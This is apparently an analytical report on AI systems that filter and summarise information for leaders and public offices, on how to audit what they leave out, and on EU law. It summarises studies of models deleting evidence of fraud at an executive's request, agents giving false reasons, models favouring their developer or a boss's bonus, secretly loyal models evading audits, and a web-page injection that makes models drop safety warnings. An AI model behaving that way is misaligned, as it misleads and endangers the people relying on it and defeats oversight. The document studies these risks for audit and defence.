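In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds precedents in imperial China. Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster, so they had court eunuchs transmit them. The eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor read first, and a report of famine that reached him after he had approved a campaign could no longer affect that decision. In 1380 a Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all power for himself. But no emperor could answer every report from the provinces, so secretaries attached a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply, and he usually accepted the one proposed.

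Niu argues that AI systems that retrieve, rank and draft documents now hold the same position as the eunuchs and secretaries who sorted rulers' papers. The history is good evidence that rulers come to depend on whoever does this sorting. It is weaker evidence that an AI system would slant what leaders see, because eunuchs and secretaries had ambitions of their own and an AI system may have none.

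*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. In its account of government, politicians still formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law is. This dependence could grow because reviewing the AI's work may itself require more AI.

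This is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The narrower argument about filters doesn't need that assumption, since existing systems can already sort a minister's papers.

### Do leaders rely on the filter, and can they check it?

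Some offices rely on these systems far more than others. Caseworkers at the Department for Work and Pensions still handle every letter, so bias in the AI that scans the letters would mostly affect who gets help first. A minister reads only what the system passes on, so bias could keep some issues from reaching them at all.

People may also rely on AI more than they realise. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) said they preferred user reviews to AI summaries, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential. The participants were not running organisations, but the result suggests that leaders who say they pay little attention to AI summaries may be wrong.

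No leader can read the 980 matters a month that the AI doesn't show them, but somebody could read a sample. In many offices, leaders could check what is left out but don't. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that a politician can judge a human adviser by past work and affiliations but can't inspect a model's training. This is a disadvantage of using AI, though an AI filter is easier to test than a human adviser.

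If another AI system does the checking, it may be biased too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but each was labelled with the name of a different model. On questions about mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled with an older Anthropic model's name 37% of the time and the one labelled with an OpenAI model's name 26% of the time. An unbiased judge would have picked each 25% of the time. OpenAI's agent did not favour its own company's label on these questions, but it did on a set of everyday requests.

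### A lean that nobody intended

A lean can come from an unintended flaw, somebody's instructions, or aims the system acquired in training. Unintended leans are well documented, and some may be harmless. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 AI summaries of news articles. On average across its measures, the summaries reduced partisan or negative content about a third of the time, far more often than they added any. This may help newspaper readers but not a minister, because anger in letters can be the first sign that a policy is going wrong.

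An omission can also change a decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) describes two AI summaries of a call between the arms maker Lockheed Martin and its investors. One left out a warning about older helicopter and missile programmes. A model that read this summary took an optimistic view of the shares, but it was neutral when it read the full text or the other summary.

An assistant's memory can make such omissions systematic. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, put 100 everyday questions to five models whose memories held a detail about the user, such as a preference for short answers. Depending on the model, 7% to 49% of answers left out a critical fact with no sign of the omission. When one user with an attached garage asked where to run a generator out of the rain, the model replied "Under an eave or awning", with no warning about carbon monoxide. A chief executive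 who once asked an assistant to keep its answers short could miss warnings for months in the same way.

A model may also favour whoever it works for. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. In some trials, the chief executive would narrowly miss a $250,000 bonus unless profits rose, and cutting research or marketing would raise them. The prospect of missing the bonus raised the recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget when the models reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3% when they reported to an outside auditor.

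The difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A follow-up test on four models gives better evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, and the cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's but only 4.2 points when it was another executive's. Three of the eight models in the main test showed no significant effect, so this bias is avoidable. Where it exists, the board is at risk because it may mistake the recommendation for neutral advice.

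### Instructions and secret loyalties

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that vendors who run an agency's AI systems could gain leverage over it. There seems to be no public case of a vendor deliberately biasing a government filter, but companies can already instruct chatbots to favour sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the effect of such instructions in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. This is encouraging, but unlike a shopper, who knows that other products exist, a minister may not know that the filter has left out any letters.

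Outsiders can also give the AI instructions. Cahyono's five models summarised a web page containing one line written for AI assistants. Two of them always recorded that line as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings. Afterwards, 93% of one model's answers and 84% of the other's left out a critical fact. Two other models were unaffected.

An insider's instructions may be harder to resist, because the system is supposed to obey insiders. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, told 16 models to monitor staff messages at a fictional company, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. Four models never did, and one of those, GPT-5.2, tried to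 get help in every run. The scenario was extreme and the models are no longer the newest, but most of them would have kept the matter from anyone who could act on it.

A human clerk might have called the police. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this check. In the full report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that an AI system could be secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Their main concern is the seizure of power, but a secretly loyal system that sorted a cabinet's papers could also rank warnings about that person or group low, without falsifying anything.

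In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small test models with a secret loyalty and found that outside testing mostly missed it, especially when the testers didn't know whom the model favoured. This shows that such a system is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has deployed one. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

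### Aims of the system's own

A model can also favour some outcomes without being told to. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user with an interesting job was offered better-paid but duller work at another company. The user asked only for research papers on whether interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape a dull job. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

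This is close to what an agenda filter does, since every paper was real and the bias came from which ones the model chose. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but most of the other models tested almost never mentioned one. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small and that it is uncertain which values they reflect. It is also unclear whether a preference for Anthropic is the model's own aim or a side effect of how Anthropic trained it.

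Models can mislead people for a goal they have picked up from context. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents divided up work on behalf of four employees in a simulated office. Private messages showed that two of the employees refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. Of 140 agents acting for these two, 135 tried to keep their employee away from him, and 107 of those gave the others false or misleading reasons. Some used only true facts, presenting a minor consideration as their real reason.

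Nobody had told the agents to deceive, but they had orders to keep private matters confidential, and another agent kept pressing them for reasons. Many people would also have made an excuse. The result shows that misleading selection can arise in ordinary work, but it does not show that the agents had plans of their own.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found more candour. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and advised a receiver who was trying to guess it. The model scored best if the guess was too high by a fixed amount, such as 0.12. Game theory predicts that an adviser with a bias of 0.12 will reveal only whether the number is above or below 0.26, because the receiver would not believe anything more precise.

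The models mostly stated the number plus their bias, so 0.40 became 0.52. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. Some models could follow the less informative strategy when given a hint, but they rarely did without one. The result is much more reassuring about exaggeration than about omission.

### Newspapers, rivals and surprises

Even a strongly biased filter would struggle to steer an organisation whose leaders have other sources of information. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. Aalborg University summarises their view as being that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the effects may be gradual at first even if AI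 is not a normal technology. If a filter changes an organisation slowly, institutions have time to respond, but the change is also harder to notice than a sudden one.

Existing institutions have strong reasons to find what a minister has missed. Opposition politicians gain from exposing it, journalists compete to report it, and rival departments bring their own figures. These checks weaken if everyone uses similar AI systems. They are strongest on subjects that interest the public, so a filter could more easily steer decisions on obscure ones, such as the terms of a maintenance contract.

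Leaders also don't always act on what they learn. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that automatically demanded repayments from welfare claimants. Newspapers were reporting its wrong demands by early 2017, but the government didn't abandon the method until late 2019. Niu argues that the scheme insulated the cabinet from the harm it did, but the main problem was what ministers did with the information they had.

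Leaders also notice surprises, but the number of surprises wouldn't reveal that a filter was leaning. In the office that leaves out 20 deserving matters a month, suppose each has a 5% chance of reaching the minister some other way. The minister would have about 12 unpleasant surprises a year and would surely ask why, but an even-handed filter would cause just as many, because it also leaves out 20 matters a month. The difference is that about 8 of the 12 would concern the supplier under the leaning filter, compared with 6 under the even-handed one. The minister would have reason to be suspicious if 10 or more concerned the supplier, but under the leaning filter that would happen in only about a quarter of years.

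### Telling a steering filter from a harmless one

A year without reported failures does not prove that a filter is harmless. Niu compared ten democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that as a country's online public services improved, it became less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure. Niu acknowledges that these countries may have had fewer failures or may have handled them out of public view. The pattern is also uncertain because the study covered so few countries.

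*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests two checks for an imagined AI system that watches online chats for bomb threats. Staff would read samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with threats they learned about elsewhere. These checks would show which threats the system missed, but to tell whether it was steering the organisation, staff would also have to ask who gains from the misses.

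The most telling sign of steering would be that a matter's rank depends on whom it would hurt. Staff could test for this with two versions of a complaint, identical except that one names the favoured supplier and the other a competitor. A harmless filter would rank them equally. If the complaint about the favoured supplier repeatedly ranked lower, and the minister had not asked for that, the filter would be steering, whatever the cause.

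Another clue is whether the leader already knows the facts that a system leaves out. A good briefing can omit familiar facts, but a steering system has more to gain by hiding facts the leader hasn't heard. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), two models that had traded on a secret tip had to say whether they had received any such information. When their manager didn't already know about the tip, one model's preference for denying it was 33 points higher than when the manager did, and the other's was 13 points higher. An accidental flaw, such as a tendency to miss unusual spellings, would be unlikely to vary with what the manager knew.

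Neither test can prove that a filter is harmless. The paired complaints can reveal that a filter favours a party only if the testers think to check for that party, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

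## How can an auditor find what was kept from the decision maker?

An auditor can test whether a filter favours one supplier by submitting pairs of complaints that differ only in the supplier named, but this can't show how many urgent letters the filter missed last year. An office's own records rarely show this either, because staff record only what happened to the letters they dealt with.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

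Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Anyone testing whether software predicts this better than judges therefore has results only for the defendants judges chose to release, who are not a random sample.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending. If a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right. But if the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there is no repayment record. Suppose the applicants in this second group make up 10% of all applicants. The lender's data don't show how many of them would have repaid, so on these cases the AI could make anywhere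 from 10 fewer mistakes per 100 applicants than the officer, if all would have repaid, to 10 more, if none would have.

The same gap appears wherever officials screen people in or out, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. In child welfare, for instance, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are seen only in the cases that officials decided to investigate, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023). The gap is harder to fill if the official knew something that the algorithm didn't, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses. For example, a judge may have released one defendant and detained another because of behaviour in court that was never recorded.

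An auditor can't measure a filter's recall, the share of urgent items it flags, from the flagged items alone. Suppose a filter flags 100 letters and 90 of them are urgent. The 10,000 letters it didn't flag might include 10 urgent ones or 900. Its recall would be 90% in the first case and about 9% in the second, but the office's records would look the same.

An auditor of letters has a great advantage over a researcher who studies bail, because the auditor can usually still read the letters that the decision maker never saw. Reading a letter will normally show whether the writer described an emergency, but not what would have happened if the office had acted. Sometimes a letter's importance becomes clear only after the office acts. For example, a complaint that a care home is cold may look trivial until an inspector visits.

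### Reading a sample of what the filter left out

An auditor could use the elusion test, which lawyers use to check what a document search missed. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of millions, and uses search terms or AI to find them. Lawyers then read a random sample of the "null set", the documents that the search or the reviewers rejected. The share of relevant documents in the sample, multiplied by the size of the null set, gives an estimate of the number missed.

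An office can do the same. Suppose an auditor reads 300 of 100,000 unshown letters and finds nothing important. If a share *p* of the unshown letters were important, the chance of finding none in *n* letters would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For 300 letters, the limit is about 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut that drug safety staff use, the "rule of 3", which divides 3 by the sample size.

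With a limit of 1%, up to 1,000 of the 100,000 letters could be important ones that the filter missed. If the filter had found 2,000 important letters, its recall could be as low as 2,000 out of 3,000, or 67%. If the auditor read 3,000 letters instead and still found no important ones, the filter could have missed at most about 100, and its recall would be at least 95%. Reading 3,000 letters at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

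The patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows how misleading a low rate can be. Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over the search, applied this rate to the null set, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that it held about 530 relevant ones. The search itself had just turned up 54, though the company had handed over others earlier. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

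The other company, O2COOL, then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more relevant documents. None of them had been in the sample, and Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, and 28 is well within the test's estimate of 530 missed documents. A sample can estimate well how much a search missed, but it is poor at finding the missing items, so an auditor should also run new searches when the estimate is high.

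A more serious weakness of elusion tests is that they usually cover only the documents the software discarded, not those that human reviewers later rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for specialists in legal document review, gives a hypothetical example with 5 million documents. The software passes 1 million of them to human reviewers, who reject three quarters.

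| Group of documents | Number | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Software discarded | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test that uses only the bottom row and assumes the reviewers were right estimates recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Using all three rows gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents.

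Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for a company that sells such services, but the problem has occurred in practice. ACEDS quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100%. When an expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the reviewers had classified it, recall was 64%. Judges in large American cases about Uber and about insulin prices have refused to accept an elusion test alone.

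In a benefits office, the middle row would be letters that the filter flagged and a caseworker then unflagged. To find out what reached the decision maker, an auditor has to sample these too, because losses compound at each stage. If a filter passes on 80% of the important letters and a private secretary passes on 70% of those, the minister sees 56%. The auditor should also mix the samples before anyone reads them, because people who know that every letter has already been rejected once tend to agree with the rejection.

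### Emergencies too rare to sample

Suppose that 5 of the 100,000 unshown letters come from people whose lives are in danger. A sample of 300 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of those 5 letters. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 45,000 letters, which would take 1,500 hours.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how to reduce this work. They built a deliberately simple filter that removed online comments containing certain keywords, and applied it to 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of which people had labelled toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those it left up. To estimate a share *p* to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, an auditor who samples at random must read about

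*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

comments. For 4.1% this is about 2,200. If only one comment in a thousand were toxic, it would be about 96,000.

Stratified sampling requires reading fewer items than simple random sampling. A second model scores every unshown item for how likely it is to be important, and the auditor groups the items by score. The auditor reads a few from each group, then reads more from the groups where important and unimportant items are most mixed, since a handful is enough for a group that is nearly all one or the other. The overall estimate weights each group by its size. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best versions required about half as much reading. A poor second model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people judge every item in the sample.

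Even half of 96,000 letters is far too many for most offices to read. To find the rarest emergencies, the auditor may do better to read all the letters that a second model scores highest. If that model put four of the five letters about mortal danger in its top 2,000, reading those 2,000 would find all four. But the fifth would be among the other 98,000, and a further sample of 300 from these would almost certainly miss it. It is probably also the kind of letter in which neither model detects the danger, such as one in which a man says goodbye to his caseworker and thanks her for her trouble.

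### Letting some low-ranked items through

An auditor can also have the filter pass on a small random share of the items it ranked low. Suppose an office does this with 1% of 50,000 low-ranked letters. If staff find that 5 of these 500 letters are important, the office has probably missed about 500 in all. With only 5 found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,160.

The calculation is the same as for an elusion test, but different people judge the letters. An auditor's reader can only say whether a letter looks important, whereas a caseworker who receives it as normal work may phone the writer and find out. The office also learns the outcomes of letters that the filter would have withheld, which helps correct the feedback that builds up when a filter is retrained on its own choices. Opening extra letters harms nobody as long as staff have the time, whereas a court could hardly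 release defendants at random to test its software.

Random checks can expose a bias that an office's normal results would hide. In Sweden, they showed that women made no more mistakes in their benefit applications than men, but the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's model selected women for investigation more than 1.5 times as often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. Investigators would have caught more women simply because they investigated more of them, and without the random checks they might have concluded that the model was right to pick them.

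The randomly drawn letters should look like all the others. If staff can tell which they are, they may skim them, and the office will underestimate what it misses. The method also suits a large team much better than a minister. In the office with 20 agenda places and 980 unshown matters, 20 of which deserve attention, giving one place a month to a random draw would turn up a deserving matter about once in four years.

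### Planting letters of known importance

Both kinds of sampling find important items only by chance. An auditor can avoid this by writing indisputably important letters, sending them in with the real ones, and recording where each ends up. If 40 of 50 planted letters reach the urgent list, the filter's estimated recall on letters like these is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The planted letters can also describe emergencies so rare that a sample would probably miss them.

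The test only shows how the system handles letters like the planted ones, and an auditor's letters are likely to be clearer than real ones, as DWP's synthetic test documents probably were. It would be better to start from real letters that staff once overlooked and change the names and details. Staff must also be able to identify the planted letters, but only after the filter and the first reader have dealt with them and before anyone sends an ambulance.

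Public audits of government triage tools are scarce, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a recall figure based on what the tool left out. The closest thing to a planted test was run in Canada, on tools that summarise rather than triage. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 "AI scribes", which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes. The province's purchasing agency had given every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with what was said.

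Of the 20 approved systems, 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 did so in both. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented something, such as a referral for therapy. Omissions were common in these tests, though two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. A doctor who read only the notes, days after the appointment, might well not have noticed any of the omissions.

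The test was also too easy to pass. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and sent in the notes, so they could have run the system several times or edited the output, though they signed a statement that they hadn't edited it. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a bidder's score, with no minimum. An auditor should run planted items through the system the office uses, without the vendor knowing which items they are.

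Once the letters exist, the auditor can send a fresh version every month to see whether recall is falling. A single audit before launch can't detect a problem that starts when the developers next retrain the model. PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy brief on language models in British policing, lists omissions among the risks of using these models for tasks such as triaging intelligence, and calls for continuous evaluation.

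### Pairs of letters and groups of people

Paired letters can also show whether a filter treats some groups of people worse than others. The idea is much older than AI. According to Head and Metaxa's lecture slides, *AI Auditing*, activists began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether the providers treated people of colour equally.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 urgent letters in standard English and rewrites each in a regional dialect without changing the facts. The filter flags both versions of 110 letters, neither version of 50, only the standard version of 30, and only the dialect version of 10. Its recall is therefore 70% for standard English and 60% for dialect. If dialect made no difference, the 40 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about twice in a thousand tests. The 50 pairs in which the filter missed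 both versions don't count as unequal treatment, so a filter can pass a paired test while missing a dangerous number of emergencies.

Paired tests can also miss discrimination. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used an algorithm to decide which students to check for improper claims. It scored students on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Students with a non-European migration background received higher scores on average, because they were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. A paired test that changed only a student's migration background would have found no difference, since the algorithm never used it.

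*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the scores of almost 300,000 students from 2014 and 2019. An earlier audit had found the disparity using group totals on origin from the national statistics office. Many auditors can't get such data because European privacy law restricts collecting information on ethnicity, so Holstege and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need this data. A program starts with all the students in one group and repeatedly splits whichever group has the most varied risk scores. It then checks, on students it has not used before, whether the group with the worst scores really differs from the rest.

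The worst-scoring group consisted largely of students in vocational education who lived near their parents, which matched the earlier audit. This result is weaker than it sounds because the program grouped students by the same three characteristics that the algorithm scored, so it was bound to find something like the algorithm's own rule. Only the statistics office's data could show that the rule disproportionately affected students with a migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, and it seems useful for that, especially with systems whose rules nobody can read directly.

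The disparity went unnoticed for over ten years, during which more than 350,000 students received a score. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. Three simple characteristics were enough to cause the disparity, so an office should audit its tool even if it is too basic to count as AI.

### Running the same inbox through another model

If an office has stored a month's letters, an auditor can run them through a different model, or the same model with a different prompt, and compare the two agendas. Suppose the office's filter and a second model each choose 20 of 1,000 matters, and 12 appear on both lists. Before interpreting the difference, the auditor should run the office's filter twice to see how much its own choices vary. If its two lists share only 13 matters, a difference of 8 between the models means very little. If they share 19 or 20, the auditor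 should read the 8 matters that only the second model chose. If the office has room for only half of the deserving matters, some of the 8 will deserve attention because something had to be left out. It would be more worrying if all 8 were about one subject, such as prisons, because that would suggest the filter tends to exclude that subject.

For a filter that is supposed to flag everything urgent, the overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many urgent items both models missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. Suppose the filter finds 40 urgent letters, the second model finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The second model found 30 of the filter's 40, or 75%. If it found the same share of all urgent letters, there are about 53 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both models missed about 3.

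This estimate assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. Models that learned from similar text tend to miss the same letters, so the true number of missed letters would be higher, perhaps much higher. Comparing the models can show that a filter missed something, but close agreement between them is poor evidence that the filter missed nothing.

### Who decides what was important?

All these methods except comparing agendas require someone to judge which items mattered, and the result can depend heavily on who that is. Suppose two people read the same sample of 300 letters from 100,000 that the filter did not show. The first judges one letter important and the second judges three important. If the filter had found 2,000 important letters, its estimated recall would be 86% based on the first reader's judgement and 67% based on the second's. Reviewers often disagree, as Makinson and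 colleagues found when they tested Consult.

Two careful readers can disagree about which letters are important. A lawyer may pick out a letter that reveals a breach of the rules, while a nurse may pick out one whose writer has stopped taking her insulin. An auditor can ask both to rate the letters and publish a separate figure based on each reader's ratings. It would also make sense for the minister to rate a small sample of letters the filter passed on and letters it held back, without seeing the filter's ranking, since the filter is supposed to serve the minister. But the minister's ratings shouldn't be the only standard, because they may favour a filter that hides unwelcome news.

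The worst choice is to test the filter against its own proxy. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* describes a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. People with poor access to care cost less, so the model treated them as healthier. An auditor who checked only whether the model predicted costs correctly might have found no fault with it. The article calls this "bias laundering", in which an audit lends public authority to a political choice about what to predict. Similarly, an auditor who tested DWP's filter for journal messages against the old keyword-based staff flags would miss whatever those flags missed.

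### What the office has to keep

An auditor can carry out little of this unless the office kept the right records from the start.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every item as it arrived, including duplicates and files the system couldn't process | Sample the unshown items, and find losses that happened before the ranking |
| The exact text that the model received | Tell a scanning error or a cut-off page from a bad judgement |
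| Each item's score and rank, and the threshold that day | Group items for stratified sampling |
| The model's version, prompt and settings | Run the same inbox again |
| Who saw the item, who changed its flag and what happened next | Separate the filter's misses from those of staff |

Few public descriptions of tools go into this much detail. DWP does say that its filter for journal messages marks each flag it adds as the model's, and that staff can add their own. Without those marks, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model or a caseworker had flagged an emergency.

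An auditor has to know that a tool exists before asking for its logs. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk*, reported that the Audit Office of New South Wales examined 26 of the Australian state's largest agencies and found that many didn't consistently register their uses of AI.

Storing every letter puts privacy at risk. Letters to a benefits department describe illness, debt and domestic abuse, and a store of millions of them would tempt thieves. One compromise is to keep the scores of all letters but the full text of only a random 1%. An office that receives 25,000 letters a day would still keep about 60,000 a year, which is plenty for an elusion test but not enough to investigate a particular case. If someone died after writing to the department, there would be a 99% chance that the office had deleted the letter, so it should keep the full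 text of all letters for at least as long as people normally take to complain.

### What outsiders can and can't learn

Outsiders have learned more about social media feeds than about any government filter. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a plain list of recent tweets. They needed only volunteers and a way to see what the accounts each volunteer followed had posted, because the tweets that the algorithm left out were public. Nobody outside a ministry can make the same comparison for its filter, because the letters it leaves out are private.

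The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. It lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. This data could in principle include what a recommender system considered but didn't show, which outsiders otherwise have to guess. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

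The figures platforms must publish are less useful. The act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but doesn't specify which indicators or who decides what counts as an error. A platform that used Wei and colleagues' keyword filter could truthfully report nearly 95% accuracy without disclosing that the filter missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall separately, because low precision means they are removing lawful speech and low recall means they are leaving illegal content up.

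None of these rights to data apply to a benefits department's post room, so outsiders have to rely on what people tell them. A charity could record when its clients wrote to the department about an emergency and when they got an answer. If 30 of 200 clients waited more than two weeks, the charity couldn't tell whether the filter, the scanner or a caseworker caused the delay, but the department could look up those 30 letters in its logs. The charity's figure would probably understate how often other people wait that long, since its clients had help with what to write.

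## What does the law require of a tool that only sorts and prioritises?

Many legal protections apply only when an authority takes a "decision" about someone. If a charity asked whether it was lawful for people in danger to wait weeks for an answer, the authority could reply that its tool takes no decisions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions says this about its letter scanner.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 appeals a month and has enough staff to decide 900. An AI tool scores each appeal on how badly the person needs the money and how likely it is that the first refusal was wrong. An officer works down the ranked list, reads each appeal in full and decides it without further help from the tool. After a year, 1,200 low-scoring appeals are still waiting, though nobody has rejected them.

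### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Developers must test these systems, manage their risks, make them keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

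A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, gives four grounds for this exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

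The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject the argument that a ranking like the agency's only prepares the officer's work. Sorting applications into fixed categories and detecting exact duplicates count as narrow procedural tasks, but scoring and ranking do not. In one of the guidelines' examples, a tool that assesses applications for unemployment support and prioritises them when resources are short is high-risk because the order affects the "timing or effective access" to the benefit. Such a tool remains high-risk even if a human must take the final decision or the tool is split into modules that look harmless separately.

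The appeals tool would therefore almost certainly be high-risk. It also evaluates each person's finances, which is a form of profiling, so none of the four grounds could exempt it. Its status is less clear if the appeals go to a court, where the annex covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The guidelines exempt a tool that labels incoming claims by type, much as PretorIA labels rulings for Colombia's Constitutional Court, but not one that recommends whether a claim is admissible. Ranking claims by urgency falls between the two.

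The guidelines are more lenient about summaries. They exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an officer deciding on healthcare benefits, because the officer "must review the relevant information in the reports". But an officer with time to read the reports would have little need for the summary. If the officer reads only the summary and it leaves out a diagnosis, that could well change the decision.

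The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and it has no entry for tools that sort a minister's post, group public comments into themes or draft a cabinet briefing. A system that ranks applicants for home care must meet the high-risk requirements, but one that picks the 20 matters a minister will see this month need not. This difference follows from the act's focus on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A minister who never hears about a failing flood wall may endanger thousands of people, but the tool that left it off the agenda has not assessed any of those people.

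The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

### Later deadlines and a shorter form

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. For a system already in use by then, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An agency that launched the appeals tool in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

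Developers decide for themselves whether a listed tool is exempt. They must record their reasoning, provide it to national authorities on request, and register the tool in an EU database. The original registration form, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, included a short summary of why the tool was not high-risk. The 2026 regulation deleted this summary and the list of countries where the tool is available. Developers must still state which of the four grounds for exemption they relied on, but not why it applies. The Commission had proposed ending registration for exempt tools.

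### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

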